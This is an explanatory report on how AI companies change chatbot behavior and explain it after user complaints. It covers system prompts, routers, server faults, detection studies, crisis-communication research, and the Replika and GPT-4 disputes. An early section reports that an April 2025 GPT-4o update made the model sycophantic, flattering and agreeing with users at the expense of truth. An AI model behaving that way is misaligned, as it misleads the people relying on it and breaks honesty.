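# How AI companies explain changes in their models' behavior after users object

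## How a chatbot's behavior changes and what users can see of it

AI companies change how their chatbots behave many times a year, usually with little fuss. Since 2023, some of these changes have set off public disputes over the companion app Replika, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. Users report that a chatbot has become colder, more flattering or lazier. Some accuse the company of changing it on purpose and hiding the change, others reply that nothing has happened, and the company eventually gives its own account. People in these disputes are often defending a model's personality, meaning the tone, warmth, deference and habits of speech they have come to expect from it.

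Outsiders struggle to tell whether a company's explanation for a change in its chatbot's behavior is true, or whether it changed anyone's mind, because most of what determines that behavior is on the company's computers.

### Where the change can happen

A chatbot that has been warm and talkative for months might one morning start answering in two flat sentences and continue that way all day, even though its user has done nothing differently. Several different events could cause this.

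The company may have retrained the model. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. That skill alone does not make a good assistant, so companies add post-training, which is further training that shapes how the model answers people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then it writes its own answers to prompts, each answer gets a score, and the training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. OpenAI bases these scores, called reward signals, on whether an answer is correct, is safe, fits the company's guidelines and is liked by users. The relative weight of these criteria shapes the final model's behavior.

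A model can become curt without its developer intending it. A training signal for correctness may favor short answers, or a new signal may dilute an old one that had kept the tone friendly. In April 2025, a faulty update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their own interest. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked good alone may have combined to cause the problem. A company can also retrain a model without changing the name users see in the menu. ChatGPT's GPT-4o kept its name through five major updates in about a year.

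A company can change a chatbot's behavior much faster by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation. Users normally do not see these instructions, and the company can rewrite them within hours without retraining the model. In January 2026, OpenAI used a system prompt update to give GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Even one added line can have effects its writers do not expect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to the company's programming tool Claude Code in April 2026, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after it had gone live.

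A chatbot's behavior may also change because a different model is answering. A router is software that decides which model handles each message. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its system card describes a router that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user explicitly asks for. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions take over. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. In September 2026 OpenAI ended automatic switching from quick answers to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, but ChatGPT can still switch by itself for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

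Product settings also affect a chatbot's behavior. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and the company sets how much they do by default. Less reasoning makes answers faster and generally somewhat worse. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default in March 2026 because long waits could make the program look frozen. Tone can also shift with the setting. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in 2026, one aim was that moving from quick answers to slower ones should not feel like switching to a different mode.

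Server faults can also degrade a model's output even when the model itself hasn't changed. Anthropic had three such faults in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025) reported that one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during its worst hour. Finally, the company may have retired the old model. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with newer models, so a user could reopen a months-old chat and get replies from a different model.

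In each of these cases, the user sees the same two flat sentences. Causes can also combine. Anthropic's April 2026 inquiry traced the complaints about Claude Code to a lowered reasoning default, a software bug and the word limit. Each affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

### Why users cannot easily check

A chatbot can answer the same question differently even when its model hasn't changed. The model builds its reply out of tokens (words or pieces of words), and normally picks each one partly at random from a weighted list of candidates. A user who repeats an old question and gets a different answer therefore can't tell from that alone whether the model has changed.

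A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary even with the random choice of words switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with that randomness disabled. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The main reason was the load on the server, which handles requests in batches. The size of a batch affects the order in which the machine adds numbers, and a different order gives slightly different rounding. With software that made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Two differing screenshots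 are therefore not proof that anybody changed anything, though the test does not show that a busy server gives worse answers.

Small tests can also make a chatbot seem to have declined when it hasn't. If a chatbot has always given curt answers 10% of the time, a user who asks it 20 questions has about a 4% chance of getting five or more curt answers by luck, which is over twice the usual rate. If 1,000 users each ran this test, about 43 would see a large decline that had not happened, and they would have more reason to post their results than the others.

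Real faults can be too rare for most users to encounter. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints that its programming tool Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and Codex Team, 2025) confirmed a bug that could make the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence, and reported that it affected under 0.25% of sessions. Users who hit the bug could show it in a screenshot, but nearly everyone else could truthfully say that Codex worked fine.

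Only the company can put these fragments together, because only the company has the logs. OpenAI's engineers traced individual complaints to the hardware that had produced the answers. They also found that some older machines performed slightly worse, which no user could have discovered, and removed them.

Outside researchers have learned more about these changes than ordinary users, mostly by testing APIs, the connections through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, rather than chat apps. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's text. Researchers collect large samples of a model's writing on different dates and apply a standard statistical test of whether both samples came from the same source. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensitive method. Some APIs return, along with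 each token, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token and to the most likely alternatives. The researchers send the single letter "x" many times and average these numbers for each token, then repeat this later. They measure change as the mean gap between the two sets of averages. To judge whether a gap is large, they randomly shuffle the earlier and later responses together many times and count how often chance alone produces a gap as big.

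Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) at ten providers every hour for more than four months, and flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked. When they asked for explanations, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

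This is good evidence that models served under a fixed name change without public explanation, but much weaker evidence about any particular complaint. The method cannot distinguish a retrained model from a new graphics card, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace return the numbers it needs. An API test also skips the system prompt and router of the chat app that most people use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could evade detection by recognizing unusual test queries and sending them to the original model.

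### What companies publish

Users mostly depend on what the company tells them, and the channels it uses differ a good deal in speed and in how much anyone can verify.

- An executive's post on social media is usually the fastest. It can admit to a problem within hours, often before anyone knows the cause, and it mainly reaches people who already follow the quarrel.
- A changelog, also called release notes, is a dated public list of changes to a product. Entries vary wildly in what they give away. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". In August 2024 it wrote of a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer it, and that describing exactly how the answers differed was still a research problem.
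- A notice inside the product reaches people who read neither. Anthropic explained Claude Code's lower reasoning default in a dialog box.
- Postmortems come from the world of software outages: published accounts of what went wrong, why the company missed it and what it will change. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update to a good one, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".
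- A published system prompt lets readers inspect the standing instructions themselves. It reveals nothing about training, routers or servers, and readers have to trust that the published text is the one in use.
- Behavior guidelines, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, set out how a company wants its models to act. If a chatbot departs from them, users can at least argue that something has gone wrong, though not what.
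- A notice of retirement gives the date on which a model will disappear. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for its model o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5.

An unannounced change is one that the company did not tell users about at the time. Calling a change unannounced is a weaker charge than calling it secret, because the company may have thought it too small to mention or, in the case of a server fault, may not have known about it.

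### When suspicion is right

In these disputes, a conspiracy theory is a claim, true or false, that a company is secretly and deliberately acting against its users. An example is "they make it worse at busy hours to save money, and lie about it". "The chatbot has got worse" is not a conspiracy theory, because it doesn't allege secret or deliberate action. Polarization is the division of the people discussing a change into hostile camps, typically those who say the company has ruined the chatbot and those who say the complainers are imagining it. Rare faults and random variation contribute to this division, because members of both camps may be accurately reporting what they saw.

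Anyone who suspected in late January 2026 that ChatGPT had begun to reason for less time, for example, was correct. OpenAI had shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 on January 10, saying that users preferred faster responses. The change appears in its model changelog in an entry dated February 4.

In other cases the change is real but the alleged motive is wrong or unsupported. According to the same changelog entry, users who had picked the Extended setting to get longer reasoning also got less of it from January 10. OpenAI called this unintentional and restored the old level. Users can make the same mistake about server faults. Anthropic wrote of its 2025 faults, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). A flat denial like this leaves the accusation unsupported, but disproving it takes more, such as a cause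 specific enough to explain who saw which symptom and when.

Sometimes nothing has changed, but this is very hard to establish, even for the company. After a week of full-time work on Codex, OpenAI's team had found no single large problem behind a steady decline. It had found several small ones, and it suspected that longer conversations and more complicated user setups were part of the trouble. Yet *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer who writes as johnzfitch, dates another fault to a version of Codex released on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The developer reported the fault, with benchmarks, in January 2026. It is unclear how many of the autumn's complaints this fault explains, but a company's failure to find a cause is weaker evidence that nothing changed than it sounds.

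In the remaining cases, nobody outside the company can tell what happened. These include the 37 shifts that Chauvin and colleagues detected and probably most complaints about chat apps, where outsiders lack even that kind of measurement.

### What would show that an explanation worked

When complaints fall after a company publishes a postmortem, the explanation may not be the cause, because companies tend to fix the problem around the time they explain it. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt and began rolling back to an earlier version of the model in the same few days in which it first explained itself. Companies sometimes compensate users at the same time, as Anthropic did when it reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers on the day of its April 2026 postmortem. Companies also tend to speak when anger is at its peak, and it usually subsides from there whatever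 they say. Complaints may even fall because the angriest customers have canceled.

Complaint counts are unreliable. During the Codex inquiry, OpenAI built a better reporting command and urged people to use it. Its engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day, partly because the company had asked for reports. Complaint counts also don't measure suspicion, since someone can stop posting because the chatbot works again and still believe that the company caused the problem on purpose.

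A company could get good evidence of an explanation's effect by showing it to a random half of the affected users and asking both halves, before and after, whether they think the change was deliberate and whether they think the company hid it. Since everyone would get the repair, a difference between the groups would be due to the explanation. OpenAI already runs similar tests, trying out new versions of its models on a small share of users before release.

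Surveying the same people more than once gives better evidence than counting posts. The effect of an explanation is easier to judge when it comes weeks after the repair than when the two come together. It would suggest that the explanation had an effect if accusations of bad intent faded while complaints about the behavior continued, or if named accusers withdrew their accusations and cited the explanation as their reason. Polarization is better measured by how the camps treat each other, which may get worse even as the number of posts falls.

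Researchers can establish what the company did and said in each dispute from 2023 to 2026, and how its accusers responded. But because none of the disputes had a comparison group, they can only guess, sometimes reasonably, that the company's words caused the response.

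## What research on apologies, explanations and conspiracy theories predicts

Researchers have run controlled experiments on situations similar to the disputes over chatbots. They have asked people to judge a politician who either confessed or was exposed by others, given students more or less explanation of a computer's decision, and argued with believers in conspiracy theories. The results suggest that an AI company's apology or explanation may not achieve much.

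### Matching the response to the blame

Situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication researcher W. Timothy Coombs, covers how organizations should respond to bad news about themselves. It starts from the idea that people look for the causes of bad events and get angry at whoever they hold responsible. People blame organizations little when they are victims, for example of a false rumor. They blame them somewhat more for accidents such as technical faults, and most for harm the organizations caused on purpose or could have prevented. A history of similar crises or of treating people badly adds to the blame, so people may judge an accident as harshly as a deliberate act.

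Under the theory, an organization's response should depend on how much people blame it. It should deny a false rumor. After an accident, it can explain that it did not intend the harm or could not control the cause. After a preventable failure, it should apologize, compensate people, or both. But a lavish response to a small accident may lead people to conclude that the problem is worse than they thought.

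This is hard to apply when a chatbot seems to have got worse. A server fault is an accident, a hidden limit on what the model will do is deliberate, and the claim that a company weakens its model at busy hours may be only a rumor. Early in a dispute, users don't know which of these they are dealing with, and sometimes the company doesn't either.

The evidence for the theory is also stronger for blame than for response strategy. Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies. The more responsible people held an organization for a crisis, the worse they thought of it, with a correlation of −0.54. The correlation between the organization's response strategy and its reputation was only 0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that blame accounts for about 29% of the differences in reputation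 and response strategy for about 5%. How much people blame a company therefore seems to matter much more than the kind of statement it issues. In his reply, *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs accepted that the theory has limits and that other approaches sometimes work better.

Denial is the riskiest response. In *State of Crisis Communication*, a review of the evidence, Coombs explains that denial protects an organization's reputation as long as people believe it had nothing to do with the crisis. If the organization turns out to have had even a small part, the denial makes the damage worse. Coombs therefore advises against denial whenever responsibility is unclear, as it is in most complaints about chatbots.

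According to the same review, when organizations communicate actively about a crisis, their stock price and reputation fall more sharply at first than those of organizations that say little, but recover faster and further. An angry reaction on the day a company publishes a postmortem is therefore weak evidence that publishing it was a mistake.

### Confessing first

Lawyers sometimes reveal a weakness in their own case before the other side can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Researchers have tested it on organizations and public figures since the 1990s, including in a 2005 study by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, and generally find that people judge wrongdoers more kindly when they confess before being exposed.

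Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, tested what a confession should contain. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who opposed corruption but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Students who learned this from an oversight committee rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 9. When the politician revealed it himself, the rating was 4.75. It rose to 5.63 if he also said why he was confessing, and to 5.73 if he instead described the investigation that had found the donation. He returned the money in every version, so returning it doesn't explain the differences.

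The effects on trustworthiness were about the same size across all six of the team's experiments, which had 1,573 participants. Confessing first improved trustworthiness slightly (r = 0.13), and adding either kind of information improved it by about the same amount again. Giving both was no better than giving one, and neither made the wrongdoer seem more competent. The result is useful for companies that don't yet know the cause of a fault, because they can still say how they found it. But the account has to reflect well on them, so a company that investigated only after weeks of user complaints may not gain much.

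Changing the subject after an apology can also make it less effective. Clementson, Zhao and Beatty (2024), in *Atoning vs. evading when caught transgressing*, randomly assigned 905 US voters to read different responses to a political scandal. Confessing first and apologizing both worked better than silence, stonewalling, deflection, or an apology followed by deflection. In the study's model, a response affects whether voters suspect a cover-up, which affects the politician's credibility and then what voters intend to do.

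Early disclosure may help AI companies less, for two reasons. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that the tactic worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, and users in the middle of a dispute usually are aware. Companies also often learn of a fault from their users, and by then it is too late to disclose it first. They can always be the first to disclose changes they make on purpose, such as a new default setting or the retirement of a model.

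### How much to explain

More information does not always increase trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec ran an experiment with 103 people taking an online course. Each wrote an essay, graded it and then received a grade based on classmates' scores that software had adjusted. Kizilcec randomly varied how much the students were told about how their grade was calculated. The first group read only that the grade came from their peers. The second also read that a statistical procedure had corrected for harsh, lenient and inaccurate graders. The third got the same explanation as the second, plus the original scores and the adjustments to them.

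Right after seeing their grade, the students answered questions about how well they understood the system and how fair, accurate and trustworthy they found it. Their average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, depended on whether the grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

| What students saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
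| Plus how the software adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Plus the original scores | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With no explanation, the disappointed students trusted the system less than the others did, by a large gap of about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). A short explanation removed the gap, but showing the original scores brought it back (d = 1.08). The explanation did not reliably change trust among students who had got the grade they expected. By analogy, users who have noticed nothing wrong with a chatbot may not care about a postmortem.

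The study is not good evidence that long postmortems backfire. The third group received information about their own results, not just a longer account of the procedure. Kizilcec suggests that the scores either confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing grade. The explanation that worked also described a procedure that made grades fairer, which is more appealing than shortening a model's reasoning to speed up its answers. Each group had only 30 to 39 students, so a larger study could produce quite different numbers.

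Another experiment in showing people the raw results went better. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users, of whom 62.5% did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. Many had assumed that friends whose posts were missing had decided to exclude them. The researchers built a program that displayed the posts Facebook had shown a user next to everything the user's friends had posted. Users who had not known about the algorithm were at first surprised and angry, but the anger often subsided once they saw which posts were missing. Two to six months later, most participants were about as satisfied with their feed as before, and participants generally felt more in control.

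This study had no comparison group, and its participants spent one to three hours in a laboratory with the researchers, which no company can offer to millions of users. Its result may differ from Kizilcec's because evidence calms people when it is less bad than they had imagined. Most of the posts that Facebook hid may have mattered little to participants, while the disappointed students saw a column of low scores that confirmed their fears.

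### When users are right and the company denies it

People who can't see how a system works make up theories about it and act on them. Researchers call these folk theories. Some teenagers, for example, believed that Facebook favored posts with commercial keywords, so they added product names to their own. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, which drew on interviews with 40 Facebook users, found ten such theories. Participants who saw an interface with hints about what the algorithm was doing quickly developed their own theories. Giving users clues therefore doesn't stop them from speculating, but it gives them more to base their theories on.

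Some of these theories are correct, and a company that denies them does a different kind of harm. In *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter (2023) studied Instagram influencers who suspected the platform of shadowbanning them, or secretly showing their posts to fewer people. Drawing on 17 interviews and a collection of online posts, she argues that platforms can exploit their reputation for knowing their own algorithms best to make users doubt what they have correctly observed, which she calls "black box gaslighting". The study can't establish how often this happens or how many users lose confidence because of it.

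The dispute over shadowbanning was partly about what the word means. According to The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?*, platforms generally deny the practice by using an older meaning of the term, while most admit that they reduce the visibility of some posts. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, notes that YouTube and Facebook openly acknowledge doing so under "borderline content" policies. AI companies can make the same kind of denial. A company that has edited a system prompt, lowered the default amount of reasoning or adjusted a router can truthfully say that it has not changed the model, even though users are getting different answers.

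### What reduces belief in conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory can survive evidence against it, because believers may treat a denial as part of the cover-up. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which people who had been made to feel left out were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. Thinking about their own values weakened this effect. In a survey and three experiments, *Suspicious of AI?* found that people who saw AI as more autonomous were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories about it, partly because they saw it as a greater threat to society.

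Persuading people to abandon conspiracy theories is possible but difficult. O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that about 40% of the interventions had worked. Ordinary counterarguments had negligible to small effects (d = 0.05 to 0.37). Warning people about false claims before they encountered them worked far better in some experiments, with effects as high as d = 1.3.

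That last figure deserves caution because the two largest effects of advance warnings came from a single paper, in which telling people about the technique beforehand largely canceled its effect. More recently, *Fighting fire with fire* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested advance warnings about vaccine and climate conspiracy theories in two studies, with 720 and 1,077 participants, and neither found any reduction in the targeted beliefs. According to an American Psychological Association statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, when warnings about misinformation do work, the effect lasts for at least a week, and for three months or more with reminders. An AI company could try something similar by telling users, before any dispute begins, that an unchanged model often gives different answers to the same question.

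The largest review, Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, found a still smaller average benefit, g = 0.16, across 56 samples with 27,996 participants. The average person who received an intervention believed in conspiracy theories less strongly than about 56% of people who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. Interventions that checked specific claims and addressed the exact belief in question could have effects above 0.3. Dates, timelines and numbers are useful details, according to Dolan (2026) in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, and offering another explanation of what happened also helps. Ridicule and general lessons in skepticism were less effective. However, 82% of the studies had a high risk of bias, and most measured beliefs only immediately after the intervention.

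Specific evidence can also persuade people when it comes from a chatbot. For *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held. Those who had named a conspiracy theory became about 10 points less confident in it on a 100-point scale. Telling participants that they were talking to an expert rather than an AI made no significant difference, so the researchers concluded that the facts had persuaded them.

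But the AI and the supposed expert weren't the parties that participants suspected, and a company accused of lying about its own chatbot is in a weaker position. People generally accept a message less readily if they doubt its source, as *The continued influence effect and situation models* explains in a summary of earlier work, and low credibility can put them on guard before they consider the content. Even a good reputation may not be enough to make a correction convincing. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, participants who had no advance warning believed a false claim more than its retraction, even when the retraction came from a source presented as an expert or as trustworthy. They believed the two about equally only when the source was presented as credible. These findings suggest that distrust will make a company's explanation less convincing, but they don't show by how much.

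Most of this research also treats belief in a conspiracy theory as a mistake to correct. In disputes over chatbots, users' accusations are sometimes true, so a drop in suspicion is desirable only if the company's account is accurate.

### Reactance

The research discussed so far concerns what people believe, but users may fully accept a company's explanation and still be furious. Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966, offers one reason. People who think they are free to do something feel an urge to regain that freedom when someone takes it away or threatens to. They may want the lost option more than before, or defy or turn against whoever removed it. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them, and people who never thought they had the freedom should not feel it.

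People can value something more after it is restricted, even when the restriction has a good reason. In the 1970s Michael Mazis compared shoppers in Miami, where an anti-pollution law had banned detergents containing phosphates, with shoppers in Tampa, where stores still sold them. The Miami shoppers thought more highly of phosphate detergents. The two cities may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide.

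A user who has picked the same model from a menu every day for a year has this kind of freedom, and loses it when the company retires the model. In the 2025 dispute over GPT-4o, complaints about losing a choice went together with protests that appealed to rights, as the theory would suggest. When the default model's tone changes, someone who has only ever used that model loses a pleasant habit rather than a choice, though they may dislike the change just as much.

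Explanations can also provoke resistance. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes how a correction can threaten people's wish for approval and autonomy and lead them to disparage the source and then the message. Telling loyal users that they are too attached to a chatbot, or that they imagined its decline, risks the same reaction.

### Four predictions

None of these experiments tested a message from an AI company, so applying them to the disputes takes some guesswork. They suggest four predictions that the record could support or contradict.

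1. Users will accuse a company of concealment less often over changes that it announced in advance than over changes that they discovered themselves. If announced changes attract just as many of these accusations, early disclosure is not helping.
2. An explanation that gives dates, a cause and the users affected will weaken accusations of bad intent more than a general apology or a flat denial will. The effect will be modest, and many accusers will not change their minds. It would count against this prediction if detailed postmortems left accusations as common as vague statements did.
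3. A denial that proves false, or true only in a narrow sense, will hurt a company more than an early admission would have, and its next dispute will begin with more suspicion. The prediction fails if users give a company that has misled them as much benefit of the doubt as before.
4. When a company removes a model that users had chosen, bringing it back will calm them more than any explanation or apology, and some will keep protesting even if they accept the company's reasons. If protests fade after a good explanation while the model remains unavailable, reactance is probably not the main cause of the anger.

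## The first disputes: Replika, GPT-4 and Gemini, 2023 and 2024

The first large dispute of this kind began in February 2023, when Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, removed erotic role-play from its chatbots without telling users. Replika's users name and customize a companion and talk to it, and roughly half had a romantic relationship with theirs. Erotic role-play had been available to subscribers, who paid about $20 a month or $300 for life.

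### Replika removes erotic role-play

At the start of the month, Replika companions that had responded eagerly to sexual remarks began to change the subject. PC Gamer reported that there were no official communications or patch notes about the change. Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and the moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

An order from Italy's data protection authority gave Luka a plausible reason to act. On February 3, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to that order. But the order covered only Italians' data,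 so it doesn't by itself explain why adults elsewhere lost the feature too.

Luka explained the change late and a little at a time. About a week after the change, the administrator of a Facebook group for Replika users passed on the company's confirmation that it no longer allowed erotic chat. A couple of weeks later, Luka's founder and chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Motherboard that the company had always intended Replika as a friend, never as an erotic app. She said that generative AI now wrote 80% to 90% of the conversation, and that some users had started romances that the chatbots then took further. The Decoder reported that she also argued Luka could not yet make such powerful models both unfiltered and safe for everyone.

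Users replied with Luka's advertisements, which had promoted "NSFW" content and "spicy selfies". Kuyda's point about safety doesn't depend on the app's original purpose, so she could have made it without a claim about the past that users could dispute with screenshots.

Some users suspected Luka of manipulating them. One wrote on Reddit that their companion was now "a brain damaged husk Luka keeps alive to lure me back". *I tell him everything that I do*, by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, cites earlier research that reported the same suspicion, as well as users who blamed legal and cultural pressure against adult content.

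Kuyda partly reversed the decision on March 24, seven weeks after the Italian order. Only customers who had signed up before February 1 could switch back to the old version, and Luka planned a separate app for romance. This time her explanation started with users' complaint that after the update their companion's "personality was gone, and gone was your unique relationship". She wrote that the only way to make up for that was to give people their partners back exactly as they were.

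The next day, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Many users may not yet have heard that they could switch, so this early figure doesn't show how many wanted to. Travis Butterworth, a customer in Denver who considered his companion his wife, restored the old version at 3 a.m. and was delighted, but then began to worry that the developers would forget about it and let it become obsolete.

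It is hard to say how the reversal affected the accusations. Henriksen and colleagues analyzed 111 Reddit posts from 2023 and 2024, along with their comments, and found users comparing unexpected changes to betrayal or abandonment by a real companion. But the researchers did not compare posts from before and after the reversal.

### Measuring the grief

De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their mood. After February 3, total posts quadrupled to 374 a day, and negative posts rose sixfold, from 23 to 141 a day. The number of posts mentioning refunds went from 3 before that date to 321 after it. Posts containing terms related to mental health problems went from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

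The researchers compared these weeks with the same period in 2022 and with another Replika update in June 2023. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points around the removal but fell slightly around both comparison dates, so the time of year or the update alone is unlikely to explain the reaction. The software that labeled the posts was fairly crude, however. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labeled as sad and found that only 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 tied it to the loss of the companion.

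These posts end before Kuyda brought the feature back, so they can't show whether that helped. The team tested whether being able to return to the old version helps in an experiment with 320 users of companion apps, who imagined that the company had just released an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to hang out, while others read that it behaved as before. Within each group, a random half also read that users could return to the old version. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn the original companion on a 100-point scale.

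| | No way back | Option to return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

Offering people a way to restore their earlier companion reduced mourning, but left it well above the level among people whose companion hadn't changed. When the companion hadn't changed, the same offer nearly doubled mourning. The researchers suggest that the offer may have made people wonder whether the company had altered something after all. If so, a company that offers a rollback to calm a false rumor could strengthen the rumor. The experiment did not include an explanation from the company, so it can't show whether one would have worked as well.

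Even an improvement can cause this reaction. In another experiment, with 302 users, those who imagined that their companion could now talk with thousands of users at once and love hundreds of them scored 40 for mourning. Those who imagined only that it understood language better scored 21, and those whose companion hadn't changed scored 14.

De Freitas and colleagues have since published a larger study of 54,861 Reddit posts, covering the 30 days before and after both the Replika update and OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. The Replika increase is more than twice as large as in the earlier study, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on how researchers select and classify posts. Among posts that expressed the loss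 of an attachment, about 20% on Replika and 15% on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

The reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI had advertised in advance, was smaller than the reaction to Luka's unadvertised update to Replika. Advance notice may have helped, but Replika's focus on intimate relationships could explain the difference on its own. Both studies also cover only people who post on Reddit, who are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users.

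### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

Complaints about GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, were much harder to judge than those about Replika, whose users could agree that something was missing. On June 3, less than three months after GPT-4's release, a user of OpenAI's developer forum compared it to a Ferrari that had turned into "a beaten up old pickup", according to Futurism. Another user complained on June 14 that it had declined steadily over the past few days. VentureBeat reported speculation that OpenAI had modified the learning algorithm, the training data or the infrastructure. Some enthusiasts believed that OpenAI had degraded the model on purpose to save computing costs.

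OpenAI replied on July 13, nearly six weeks after the first of those posts. Peter Welinder, its vice president of product, tweeted, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber," and said each new version was smarter than the last. He hypothesized that people notice more problems when they use a model more heavily. The Decoder reported that he asked for examples and said one of those he received was a bug.

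Less than a week later, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published measurements that appeared to refute him. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released to developers in March and June. The researchers asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime, telling it to reason step by step. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. The average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4 because the June version skipped the reasoning and just wrote "No". The older and cheaper GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 7.4% to 86.8%.

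Confino (2023) reported the result in Fortune under a headline about ChatGPT's accuracy falling from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem". It seemed to confirm what some people had been complaining about for weeks.

But all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed this and, for *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They chose products of two primes and left out any with a factor below 30, so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version almost always guessed prime and the June version almost always guessed composite, usually without doing the arithmetic. Even when the March version listed every divisor it needed to check, it concluded without trying them that none worked.

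A simplified calculation shows how much the scores depend on which numbers are tested. Suppose the March version answers "prime" 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4% of the time, whatever the number is. On a test with 500 primes and 500 composites, they would score as follows.

| | Primes right | Composites right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| March version | 488 | 12 | 500 of 1,000 |
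| June version | 12 | 488 | 500 of 1,000 |

Both versions would do as well as random guessing. A test with only primes makes a change in guessing habits look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

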